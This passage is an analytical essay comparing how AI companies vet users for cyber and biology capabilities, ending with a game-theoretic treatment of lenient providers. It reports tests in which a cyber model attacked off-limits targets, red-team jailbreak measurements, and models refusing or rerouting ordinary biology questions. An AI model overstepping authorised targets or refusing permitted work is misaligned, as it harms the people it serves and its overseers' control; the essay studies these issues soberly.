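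OpenAI describes the factors it weighs but doesn't publish a comparable list of proofs. Organisations may have to describe their cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they are checked by Persona, the verification company Anthropic also uses. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that these checks include a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This factor has little to do with trustworthiness, and it could favour a large security vendor over an equally honest consultant.

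In August, OpenAI announced that both tiers were open to approved individuals. It now offers Red only to organisations, with exceptions for some individuals.

Google's programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. It launched with more than 650 partners. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and their record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google mentions academic research as a permitted purpose but describes no way for an independent researcher to apply.

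The companies also divide permitted work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic allow malware analysis in their lower tiers and reserve penetration testing for higher ones. Google puts malware analysis and authorised threat simulation under one set of rules. In every tier, Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. Some clients pay testers to run these attacks on their systems, so even a firm in the highest tier might be unable to use Claude for all its lawful work. All three companies restrict work for clients or resale of access, and Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product.

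### Account security and data retention

An approved account is attractive to thieves, so the programmes call for stronger protection than a password. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device connected to a computer or phone. The secret on the device can't be copied, which is why a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September and later gave existing members until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate process.

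OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber further by accepting API requests only from network addresses it has approved, so a thief who stole a key would normally also need to get inside the customer's network. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also added identity requirements and more monitoring of high-risk requests.

Anthropic requires organisations in Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the hacker who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys would have needed new ones every week. From 15 December 2026, the tier will require phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allow static or long-lived keys. The higher tiers add controls on staff devices and outgoing network traffic,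 and checks on employees' backgrounds.

Much of this depends on customers telling the truth. Anthropic's console can check whether a workspace still uses API keys and keep it inactive until the setting is corrected, but it can't verify that an employer ran a background check.

Anthropic also caps the number of users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. API customers that exceed the cap lose access in every workspace, and every administrator of the organisation counts towards it. The cap reduces the number of people who can misuse the access or lose their credentials, though it won't stop a dishonest employee.

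Monitoring depends on keeping records. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme by default, although an organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats retention separately from Daybreak approval, except that a customer must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

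Security researchers have reason to worry about these records, which may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared that OpenAI would train models that competed with their businesses. Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Providers have to monitor vetted users closely to find dishonest ones, but honest researchers may stay away if they don't trust a provider with their work.

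The table compares the published rules at the start of December 2026.

| | OpenAI Daybreak (tiers since August 2026) | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program (tiers since October 2026) | Google Fairwind (since September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Blue: adults, organisations and governments. Red: organisations. GPT-6 Cyber: Red organisations with a separate approval | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations | Governments, critical infrastructure, core technology platforms and security partners |
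| **Evidence** | Individuals: ID and trust signals. Organisations: capabilities, intended work and other information on request | Defense: identity and a description of the work. Red Team: proofs by type of applicant. Specialized: authority to test critical systems and a need for the tier | Google's own check of security history and ethical record |
| **Account security** | Individuals: hardware key. GPT-6 Cyber: approved network addresses | Defense: multi-factor authentication and seven-day keys, stricter from 15 December. Higher tiers: also device and network controls and background checks | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, user-level sign-in and tracking of employee use |
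| **Permitted work** | Blue: code review, malware analysis, incident response and testing of repairs. Red: authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Defense: incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws. Red Team: penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized: testing of critical infrastructure | Authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research |
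| **Prohibited work** | Unauthorised or malicious activity; use for customers; resale | Mass destruction, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and requests with stated malicious intent; unapproved use for customers | Work outside defence and research; sharing or selling access |
| **Seat limits** | None stated | Defense: no default limit. Red Team: 75. Specialized: 25 | No number stated; only internal security, incident-response and testing teams |
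| **Data retention** | Separate from approval; extra set-up for GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention | Required, with exemptions for some organisations | Not stated in the launch announcement |
| **Review time** | No target stated | Defense: two days. Red Team: two weeks, currently longer. Specialized: no target | "As soon as we can" |
| **Grounds for removal** | Individuals: loss of the required plan or account security; other eligibility or policy decisions | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies; serving customers without approval | Not stated in the launch announcement |

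The largest gap in OpenAI's published rules is that they don't state the standard an applicant has to meet. OpenAI says what it may ask organisations about, but not which answers are good enough. Individuals who fail verification get no more explanation than they would after OpenAI's ordinary identity check. OpenAI also says Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its main help pages for the programme don't list the regions.

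Anthropic's applicants can see much more of the standard, but not why a firm with the right proof might still be rejected. It is also unclear from the rules whether the US government can veto a Specialized application or only advise on it, which matters to foreign companies that test their own countries' power grids. Google's launch announcement and programme description mention background checks but not what would disqualify an organisation.

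### The August 2026 removals

In August 2026 some individual researchers lost their Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI says on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error. It emailed those affected, asking them to verify again and apply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

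The help page gives no date. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access on 19 August after using the service normally the day before. Another reported that they had been approved for more than a month, verified again when asked, and then learned they were ineligible. According to that user, support staff said they could not restore the old result or change the new one.

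OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it removed or what the error was. The faulty process may have approved people it should have rejected, and OpenAI withdrew their access when it noticed. If so, some of them had used a model with reduced safeguards for weeks without a valid check. Or the process may have recorded valid checks incorrectly, so that properly verified people had to start again. The second user's rejection fits the first explanation better, but the requirements may have changed in the meantime.

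If another provider had relied on OpenAI's approvals, it would have needed to know which explanation was right. It should have removed the same people at once if the first was right, but if the second was right, removing them would have repeated OpenAI's mistake.

Applicants can also be stopped at an earlier step, even after passing an outside company's identity check. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company described passing Persona's check, only for OpenAI to respond that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. The researcher was already in Anthropic's programme, which had verified them instantly. They suspected a bug, though OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose.

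### Whether vetting reduces misuse

None of the three companies has published figures showing whether vetted customers misuse models less than others do. Their programme documents don't give the number of applications refused or of approved customers later removed for misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identification and information about professional use won't prevent all misuse. It says these measures, combined with other safeguards, meaningfully reduce the risk, but doesn't quantify the reduction.

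The existing figures measure how the models behave. To test whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack only the targets a researcher had authorised, OpenAI gave it a difficult task surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Riley reported that the model attacked something off limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in no runs once OpenAI added its safety instructions. This is useful evidence about whether a model might overstep on its own, but it doesn't help with customers who lie about which systems they may test, because the model would treat those systems as authorised.

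It is reasonable to expect vetting to help, because a criminal has to supply a real identity or obtain someone else's, and for Anthropic's Red Team tier also needs a business with a track record. This takes time and leaves evidence for investigators. The checks probably deter casual offenders more than organised groups, which can set up a company, hire qualified testers or take over an approved account. Providers seem to take account theft seriously, since they require hardware keys and short-lived credentials.

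Even with access to the companies' records, it would be hard to measure the effect of vetting. If 1 in 1,000 approved customers lost their accounts for misuse, compared with 1 in 500 ordinary ones, the difference might be because vetting kept dangerous people out, or because approved customers are largely security professionals who would have behaved well anyway. Providers also monitor the two groups differently, and a request that breaks the rules on an ordinary account may be permitted on an approved one. Anthropic's count of accounts banned for cyber violations doesn't provide a comparison because it ended in March 2026, before the company introduced the three tiers.

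The August error may have given OpenAI a better way to test whether its check keeps out harmful users. If the faulty process approved people who should have failed, OpenAI can compare its records of what they did with those of properly verified members, who had the same reduced safeguards. More misuse among the wrongly approved would suggest that the check had been keeping some harmful users out. If there was no difference, the check might be adding little beyond inconvenience, although serious attackers are rare and a small group could easily include none over a few weeks. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

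## Vetted access to biology capabilities

OpenAI's main programme for biologists admits only organisations, whereas a freelance security researcher can apply for the lowest cyber tier at OpenAI or Anthropic. One reason for requiring an organisation is that acting on a model's biological advice usually takes a laboratory, and laboratories that work with dangerous organisms generally have biosafety staff who know their projects. Companies that make DNA to order already rely on such staff. They often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, as Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

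The worst possible harm is also larger in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports tests showing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. A provider that believes this will turn away many honest scientists to avoid approving a dangerous one.

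In biology, protective and harmful work overlap even in their laboratory steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and a common blood-pressure drug came from research on snake venom.

### OpenAI's programmes

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company activated stronger safeguards in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. It then began building a special access programme for selected institutions that had service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

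Organisations with no existing agreement can now apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also be consistent with the institution's mission, which should be easy to show for a hospital that studies antibiotic resistance but not for an advertising agency asking about virology.

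The mission test is much weaker against someone inside a suitable institution. A virologist with harmful intentions at a virology institute can state a purpose that fits its mission. The test could also count against honest newcomers, such as a software company starting its first diagnostics project.

OpenAI addresses the insider problem through its contract. The application form has the customer declare that it has:

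- ways for staff to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel;
- controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme.

The customer also promises to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. Because suspicion is enough, a university might have to report one of its scientists long before it finished its own inquiry. If someone violates the terms while using the customer's access and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer has to cover the cost, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

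These terms give an institution strong reasons to watch its own staff. That is useful because colleagues can notice an unexplained experiment or a missing sample, while OpenAI sees only what people type. But the terms work only if the institution is honest, because one that was part of a weapons programme could make every declaration and never report anything.

Approval covers only the activities described in the application, and the customer must tell OpenAI if the information in it changes materially. The permitted categories range from drug and vaccine development to regulatory work and supervised teaching. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary.

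GPT-Rosalind, a separate OpenAI model for life-science research, has its own application process. In July 2026 it was available to eligible institutions as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Request access* listed three principles for choosing them: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and secure control of access. The person who submits the form must also pass a government ID check. The institution then gives access only to staff with "a defined, approved need".

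By early December OpenAI had expanded access for eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*. Organisations still needed an eligibility review to access the model through the API.

Rosalind Biodefense is a sponsorship scheme within this system. OpenAI pays for developers of defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind and gives them practical support. These tools might, for example, detect outbreaks early or model how they spread. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

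### Anthropic's biology safeguards and access programme

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions so that it could offer the model for other subjects while it worked on a more precise classifier. When its existing classifier detected biology, the system passed the request to a less capable Opus model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the rerouting provoked an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

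On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. The company had first rewritten the rules defining which content to block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

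This figure means that roughly six in seven of the original block's interventions were on requests that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to stop, even if the new classifier is right about every request it still catches. Students, healthcare workers and patients asking about laboratory results gained most from the change. Fable 5 still passed on requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

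Anthropic planned to serve those professionals through a vetted programme. On 27 August it said it was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. Everyone else in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models for now. As with the highest cyber tier, the announcement didn't explain what part the government would play in choosing participants.

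The programme now has a public application route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that permit more biology work. By mid-November it included Mythos 5.2, the newest restricted model, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted organisations.

Like the version 5 pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, so approval mainly changes the safeguards. In one protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the older Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer who is refused access is therefore probably hindered more by the safeguards than by the difference between these models.

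Approved users give up some confidentiality. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Drug companies guard their unpublished compounds closely, and some will hesitate to leave them on another company's servers. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data themselves. Until then, it exempts customers who already have zero data retention only in the cyber programme.

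### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The most detailed public proposal for grading access to biological AI comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its framework, by Carter and Butchello, covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as models that predict protein shapes. Many of these tools come from university groups that have never had to check a user's identity.

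The developer first grades the tool. The main question is how far someone could misuse it to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, easier to produce or harder to detect. The framework lists possible misuses for eight types of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Three other features can raise the grade:

- The developer trained or tested the tool on new experimental data, especially about pathogens.
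- The tool can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.
- The tool works across many kinds of organism.

The grade then determines who may use the tool. The requirements are lower for API users than for those who download the full model, because a developer that hosts the tool can monitor its use and keep safeguards in place. Someone with a full copy can remove the safeguards and pass the copy on.

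| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of biological sequences, not validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one type of virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
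| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

"Identifiable and legitimate" is a modest standard. The developer checks an email address or phone number automatically and confirms that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group. To accept a user's reason for access, it would also verify their identity by video call or government ID and look for a connection to science, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, it would check grant documents or the institution's oversight of the work, and contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers require more than this before filling their riskiest orders, presumably because they ship a physical product.

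Carter and Butchello also want developers to consider these risks before training a tool, while they can still choose different data or plan for restricted access. Developers should record what they learn from managing access and work out good practice together. Funders should offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow the procedures, since a university group with high staff turnover may struggle to keep checking users for years.

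The framework is based on interviews, case studies and an expert workshop, and it contains no measurements of whether such checks reduce misuse. It also leaves a lot to judgement. Two developers could disagree about whether a model that works on several related viruses belongs at level 3 or level 4, and the level affects who can download it.

Google DeepMind similarly divides access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only people who demonstrate an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the full model. Unlike the framework, Google separates commercial users from non-commercial ones, and a dangerous person could be in either group. AlphaFold 3 resembles the framework's example of a level 1 model, which everyone could download.

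### How the companies' rules compare with the framework

No single one of the four levels suits every use of a frontier model. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 would probably put it at level 4. If Anthropic applied that level to the whole model, everyone would have to prove their identity and give a scientific reason even to ask about a blood test. Classifiers let Anthropic leave ordinary questions open to everyone and restrict dual-use research to people it has vetted.

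The classifier's boundary therefore matters as much as the entry conditions. If two providers accepted the same scientists into their programmes but only one blocked molecular design for ordinary users, a medicinal chemist would have to apply to that provider but could start work with the other immediately. A common standard that covered only applications would not address this difference.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than the framework's for people who are not ordinary users. Under the framework, an independent scientist with a verified identity and a reason to use a tool could access it through an API, even at level 4. If the scientist's publications or employer didn't settle the matter, Carter and Butchello would let the developer accept a reasonable explanation. OpenAI requires an organisation, as well as insider controls and incident reporting, which the framework doesn't mention.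 A general model that can help with many stages of a project may justify the extra caution.

The two approaches also differ in who checks the user. Suppose a visiting student wants to use a high-risk tool at an approved university. Under the framework, the developer or the platform hosting the tool would check the student. For GPT-Rosalind, the university decides whether the student needs access. The university probably knows the student better than OpenAI could, but universities won't all be equally careful. Another provider that relied on OpenAI's approval would learn that OpenAI had approved the university, but almost nothing about the student.

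Neither method would reliably stop a scientist with a genuine post, as the scientists at Biopreparat had. Both are better at keeping out people with no scientific background, who are also the people most likely to need a model's help.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for judging legitimacy, because the usual measures are biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person to judge the evidence rather than an automated check. They were discussing legitimacy checks in general, not the AI companies' programmes.

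The same problem could arise under OpenAI's terms. A start-up with three scientists can name one of them as responsible for insider threats, but it can hardly separate duties or investigate a suspected colleague independently, whereas a large drug company has departments for this. The published criteria don't specify whether a small organisation can meet them in a simpler way, or how much evidence is enough to show "clear public benefit" for GPT-Rosalind. An experienced compliance team can guess what a reviewer wants, but a small laboratory may decide not to apply.

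Carter and Butchello therefore recommend transparent and consistently applied criteria. Publishing more detail also tells dishonest applicants what to prepare. But evidence such as a biosafety officer's confirmation is hard to fake even for someone who expects the request, so providers could safely publish at least that part of the standard.

The companies have partly addressed the problem of access. OpenAI says Rosalind Biodefense is open to qualified applicants anywhere and welcomes academic and non-profit teams. Its sponsorship could remove the cost for a small public-health laboratory in a poorer country, if the laboratory is building a defensive tool and passes the vetting. The sponsorship does not help a similar laboratory working on crop disease.

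In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 subscriptions to scientists around the world, with standard places free for a year. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can register and add other researchers. This helps with cost, but at the time biologists on the scheme could still use only Opus models for their professional work unless they got separate approval for stronger ones.

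Anthropic has answered the complaint about broad blocks more directly. It says it knew that Fable 5's safeguards would frustrate legitimate users but chose them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good defence of a temporary block at launch, but it is weaker for lasting restrictions because the burden on scientists grows with time. The defence then depends on how many of them the access programme reaches.

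Being sent back to an Opus model has also become less useful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in September, after the release of Opus 5.5, in which a researcher and a molecular biologist colleague asked several models about a laboratory method used to diagnose infections. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models all answered. The colleague marked Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best answers from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%. One expert's marks on a single question don't establish which model is better at biology, and a question about a diagnostic method doesn't test how these models would respond to a dangerous request. But the whole comparison cost $4.59, and the researcher didn't have to apply for access to get the answers that Opus 5.5 refused to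 give.

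## When one lenient provider undoes the strictness of the others

Opus 5.5's refusal to explain a diagnostic method barely hindered the researcher, because other models answered the same question. If dangerous customers could switch as easily, a strict provider's checks would protect nobody, and everyone's safety would depend on the most lenient provider. Economists have studied shared goods of this kind since the 1980s, and their work helps show when this would happen.

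### How separate efforts combine

A public good benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions can combine in other ways. If n people contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, the basic cases are:

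- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If several providers pay into a fund for safety research, their payments add up.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If one provider invents a better classifier and publishes the method, the others can use it and their own weaker attempts no longer matter.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, recall Hirshleifer's example of a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe all the islanders are.

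Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out how much effort people would choose to make. Person i gains vᵢ if the system holds and bears a cost of cᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability that the system holds rises with effort, but by less with each extra unit. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, makes all the effort and the others make none. When it depends on the weakest link, nobody has a reason to exceed the smallest contribution, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

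For example, if P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, each provider's preferred level of protection is 1 − c/v. Effort costs both providers 1 per unit, but provider A values protection at 8 and provider B at only 2. A would choose 87.5% and B would choose 50%, so both end up at 50%. The level that maximises their combined payoff is 80%. At that level, A would be better off by about 1.5 and B worse off by about 0.3, so A could pay for B's extra checks and still be better off. An AI company would be more likely to give a rival a classifier or a vetting method than cash, but either tool would also lower B's costs.

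In this model, v includes only the provider's own gains and losses. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would be neither the provider nor its customers, so even the level that A prefers may be too low for the public.

### The argument and its premises

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, applies the weakest-link idea to AI safeguards. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, and will either give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model that helps. For customer checks, the argument needs four premises:

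1. Several providers' models are close substitutes for what the dangerous customer wants to do.
2. A customer whom one provider refuses will look elsewhere.
3. Each further attempt is cheap.
4. Providers don't tell each other whom they have refused.

Whether models are close substitutes depends on the task. Almost any recent model could write fluent fraudulent emails, but someone who wants to chain several exploits together has fewer choices, because OpenAI's general model completed almost none of the advanced requests that its specialised cyber model could handle. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5's most dangerous biological capabilities were available nowhere else, no other provider could undo Anthropic's checks on them until it had a comparable model. A company that claims its model is uniquely dangerous can't consistently argue that checking customers is pointless because its rivals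 don't check theirs.

Whether refused customers look elsewhere depends on how much they want the capability. Someone who has planned an attack for months will probably keep trying, while someone who asked out of anger or curiosity may stop. Several customers are documented to have continued with other models, including the operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned. Many of those who switch providers will be honest, such as a chemist whose documents were incomplete, and safety does not suffer when they find another provider.

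Trying again is easier for some kinds of access than for others. An ordinary account may take only an email address, or at most a photograph of an ID, while an impostor would need a convincing testing business to enter Anthropic's Red Team tier. But an attacker who can use any of several models only has to meet the most lenient provider's conditions.

Attackers may not need vetted access if they can get past the safeguards on an ordinary account. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models in July 2026, looking for methods that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. They found none for two of the models and many for the other two, and the estimated cost of finding one differed more than a hundredfold. The dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so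 the ranking is more informative than the prices. A company that vets applicants carefully but sells an ordinary model with weak safeguards still counts as lenient here.

When an applicant refused by one provider applies to another, the second provider usually sees a new customer with no history. There are exceptions in serious cases, such as when OpenAI disrupted an actor that Anthropic had flagged.

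### Why the strict minimum is only an approximation

Let qᵢ be the probability that provider i's checks and safeguards together stop a particular high-risk applicant. If the providers' decisions are independent, all n providers stop the applicant with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, and the applicant gets past at least one with probability 1 minus that product. The table compares this with a strict minimum, which counts only the most lenient provider.

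| Each provider's chance of stopping the applicant | Applicant gets in somewhere | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 | 46% | 40% |
| 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 | 41% | 40% |
| 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 | 14% | 5% |

Raising both strong providers to 0.99 helps a little, and raising the weak one to 0.95 helps much more, mainly because the weak provider has more room to improve. One extra percentage point at the weak provider lowers the applicant's chances by 0.90 points, and one at a strong provider lowers them by 0.57. Customer checks are therefore what Arce and Sandler call a "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the larger ones still count. They consider such goods more common in practice than the strict version.

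The number of providers also matters, which the strict minimum leaves out. An applicant who tried ten providers, each with a 0.95 chance of stopping them, would get past at least one about 40% of the time, the same as with a single provider that stops only 60% of such applicants. A common standard for customer checks might therefore have to become stricter as more companies sell comparable models. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the applicant could try each of the original three providers twice, with independent results, the chance of success would rise from 46% to 71%.

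The decisions probably aren't fully independent, since a forged passport that fools one provider may fool another, particularly if both use the same verification company. If everyone who got past a strong provider would also get past the weak one, the applicant's chance would be exactly the 40% that the strict minimum gives. The applicant's actual chance in this example is likely between 40% and 46%, assuming one attempt at each provider.

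These calculations also assume that all the models are equally useful to the attacker. Suppose instead that the lenient provider's model is worth only a fraction h of what the two strict providers' models are worth, and that the attacker uses the best model they can get. On average they obtain

(1 − q₁q₂) + q₁q₂(1 − q₃)h

of the full value, where q₃ belongs to the lenient provider. The first part covers attackers who get into at least one strict provider, and the rest covers those who have to settle for the weaker model.

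| Value of the lenient provider's model (h) | Original checks | Both strict providers raised to 0.99 | Lenient provider raised to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 41% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% | 22% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% | 11% |

Tightening the lenient provider's checks is still the better improvement when its model is worth half as much as the leaders'. The ranking reverses only when its model is worth less than about 22% as much. A lenient provider can therefore undo much of the leaders' work with a weaker model, but it does little damage if that model is far behind. An open-weight model is an extreme case because anyone can use it, so providers' checks can restrict access only to the capabilities it lacks.

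### How a race to the bottom differs

The weakest-link argument holds even if no provider lowers its standards, because a small, lenient company can let dangerous customers in while its larger rivals stay strict and hardly notice the lost business. In a race to the bottom, strict providers relax their checks because the checks drive away paying customers. That pressure comes from honest customers who don't want to hand over a passport, can't wait weeks for a decision or are wrongly rejected, since dangerous customers are too few to create it.

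*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a similar process in AI development. A company that spends less on safety can move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. Drug companies also value speed, but they don't usually do this. The paper suggests that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

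Game theory has two simple models of the providers' choice. Suppose providers A and B can each be strict or lenient. Each pair of numbers gives their payoffs, with A's first, and a higher number is a better result.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A strict, B lenient | 1, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A lenient, B strict | 5, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both lenient | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

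In the prisoner's dilemma, each provider does better by being lenient, whatever the other does. If provider B is strict, provider A gets 5 by being lenient and 4 by being strict. If B is lenient, A gets 2 by being lenient and 1 by being strict. B faces the same choice, so both choose leniency and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were strict.

In the assurance game, each provider does best by matching the other. If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict and 3 by being lenient. If B is lenient, A gets 0 by being strict and 2 by being lenient. If A thinks B will be strict with probability p, strictness is worth 4p on average and leniency is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should be strict only if p is above two thirds. Two providers that both want strict checks could therefore remain lenient because neither is confident enough that the other will be strict.

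A pure weakest-link good leads to an assurance game, because a provider that is strict alone pays for its checks and gets no protection in return. Under the product formula, too, strictness is more worthwhile when other providers are strict. Raising one provider's chance of refusing an applicant from 0.60 to 0.95 lowers the applicant's chance of getting in somewhere by 13 percentage points if the other two are at 0.60, and by 32 points if they are at 0.95.

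Lost sales can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the only lenient provider won enough business to raise its payoff from 3 to above 4, each provider would do better by being lenient, whatever the other did.

### Remedies for each game

Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for leniency would reduce the 5 in the table to 3 and the 2 to 0, so strictness would always be the better choice. A promise to be strict wouldn't be enough, because each provider would gain by breaking it.

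Courts could impose the penalty through damages. Varian finds that the right rule for a weakest-link good is negligence, under which a court sets a level of due care and only a party that falls short of it pays for the losses. Strict liability makes one party pay however careful it was. The other party is then fully compensated and has no reason to make an effort, even though a weakest-link good needs effort from everyone. The standard of care would also help in an assurance game, because it gives everyone a level to aim for.

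In an assurance game, providers mainly need reliable information about what the others do. Varian shows that when one party acts first and the others can see its choice, a weakest-link group reaches the highest level that all its members would accept. In the assurance game above, A could publicly become strict and expect B to follow, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma B would stay lenient and take the payoff of 5.

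Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least in weakest-link games, where the smallest contribution decides the outcome. But these games can be stable at any level that all members match, from zero up to the lowest level that any member prefers. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, note that experiments give only qualified support to the idea that groups settle on the best of these outcomes.

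Private information makes agreement harder. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show that if participants know only their own costs, even the best outcome of a weakest-link game is inefficient. AI providers don't know what vetting costs their rivals and can't easily see how well their rivals vet customers. Published entry conditions show what applicants must submit, but not how often reviewers approve the wrong people. OpenAI's August error suggests that a provider may not always know how often its own reviewers do this. Independent tests of providers' decisions would therefore give rivals better assurance than published rules alone.

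A formal agreement might also change little. Arce and Sandler point out that countries that signed the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions had on average made two thirds of the required cuts before anyone drafted it. AI companies could likewise agree on checks they already perform. Such an agreement would still help in an assurance game if it convinced each company that the others wouldn't relax their checks, but it wouldn't bring a lenient provider up to standard.

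### Evidence about which game providers are in

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation:

- The companies trust one another.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- They lose a lot if none of them does.
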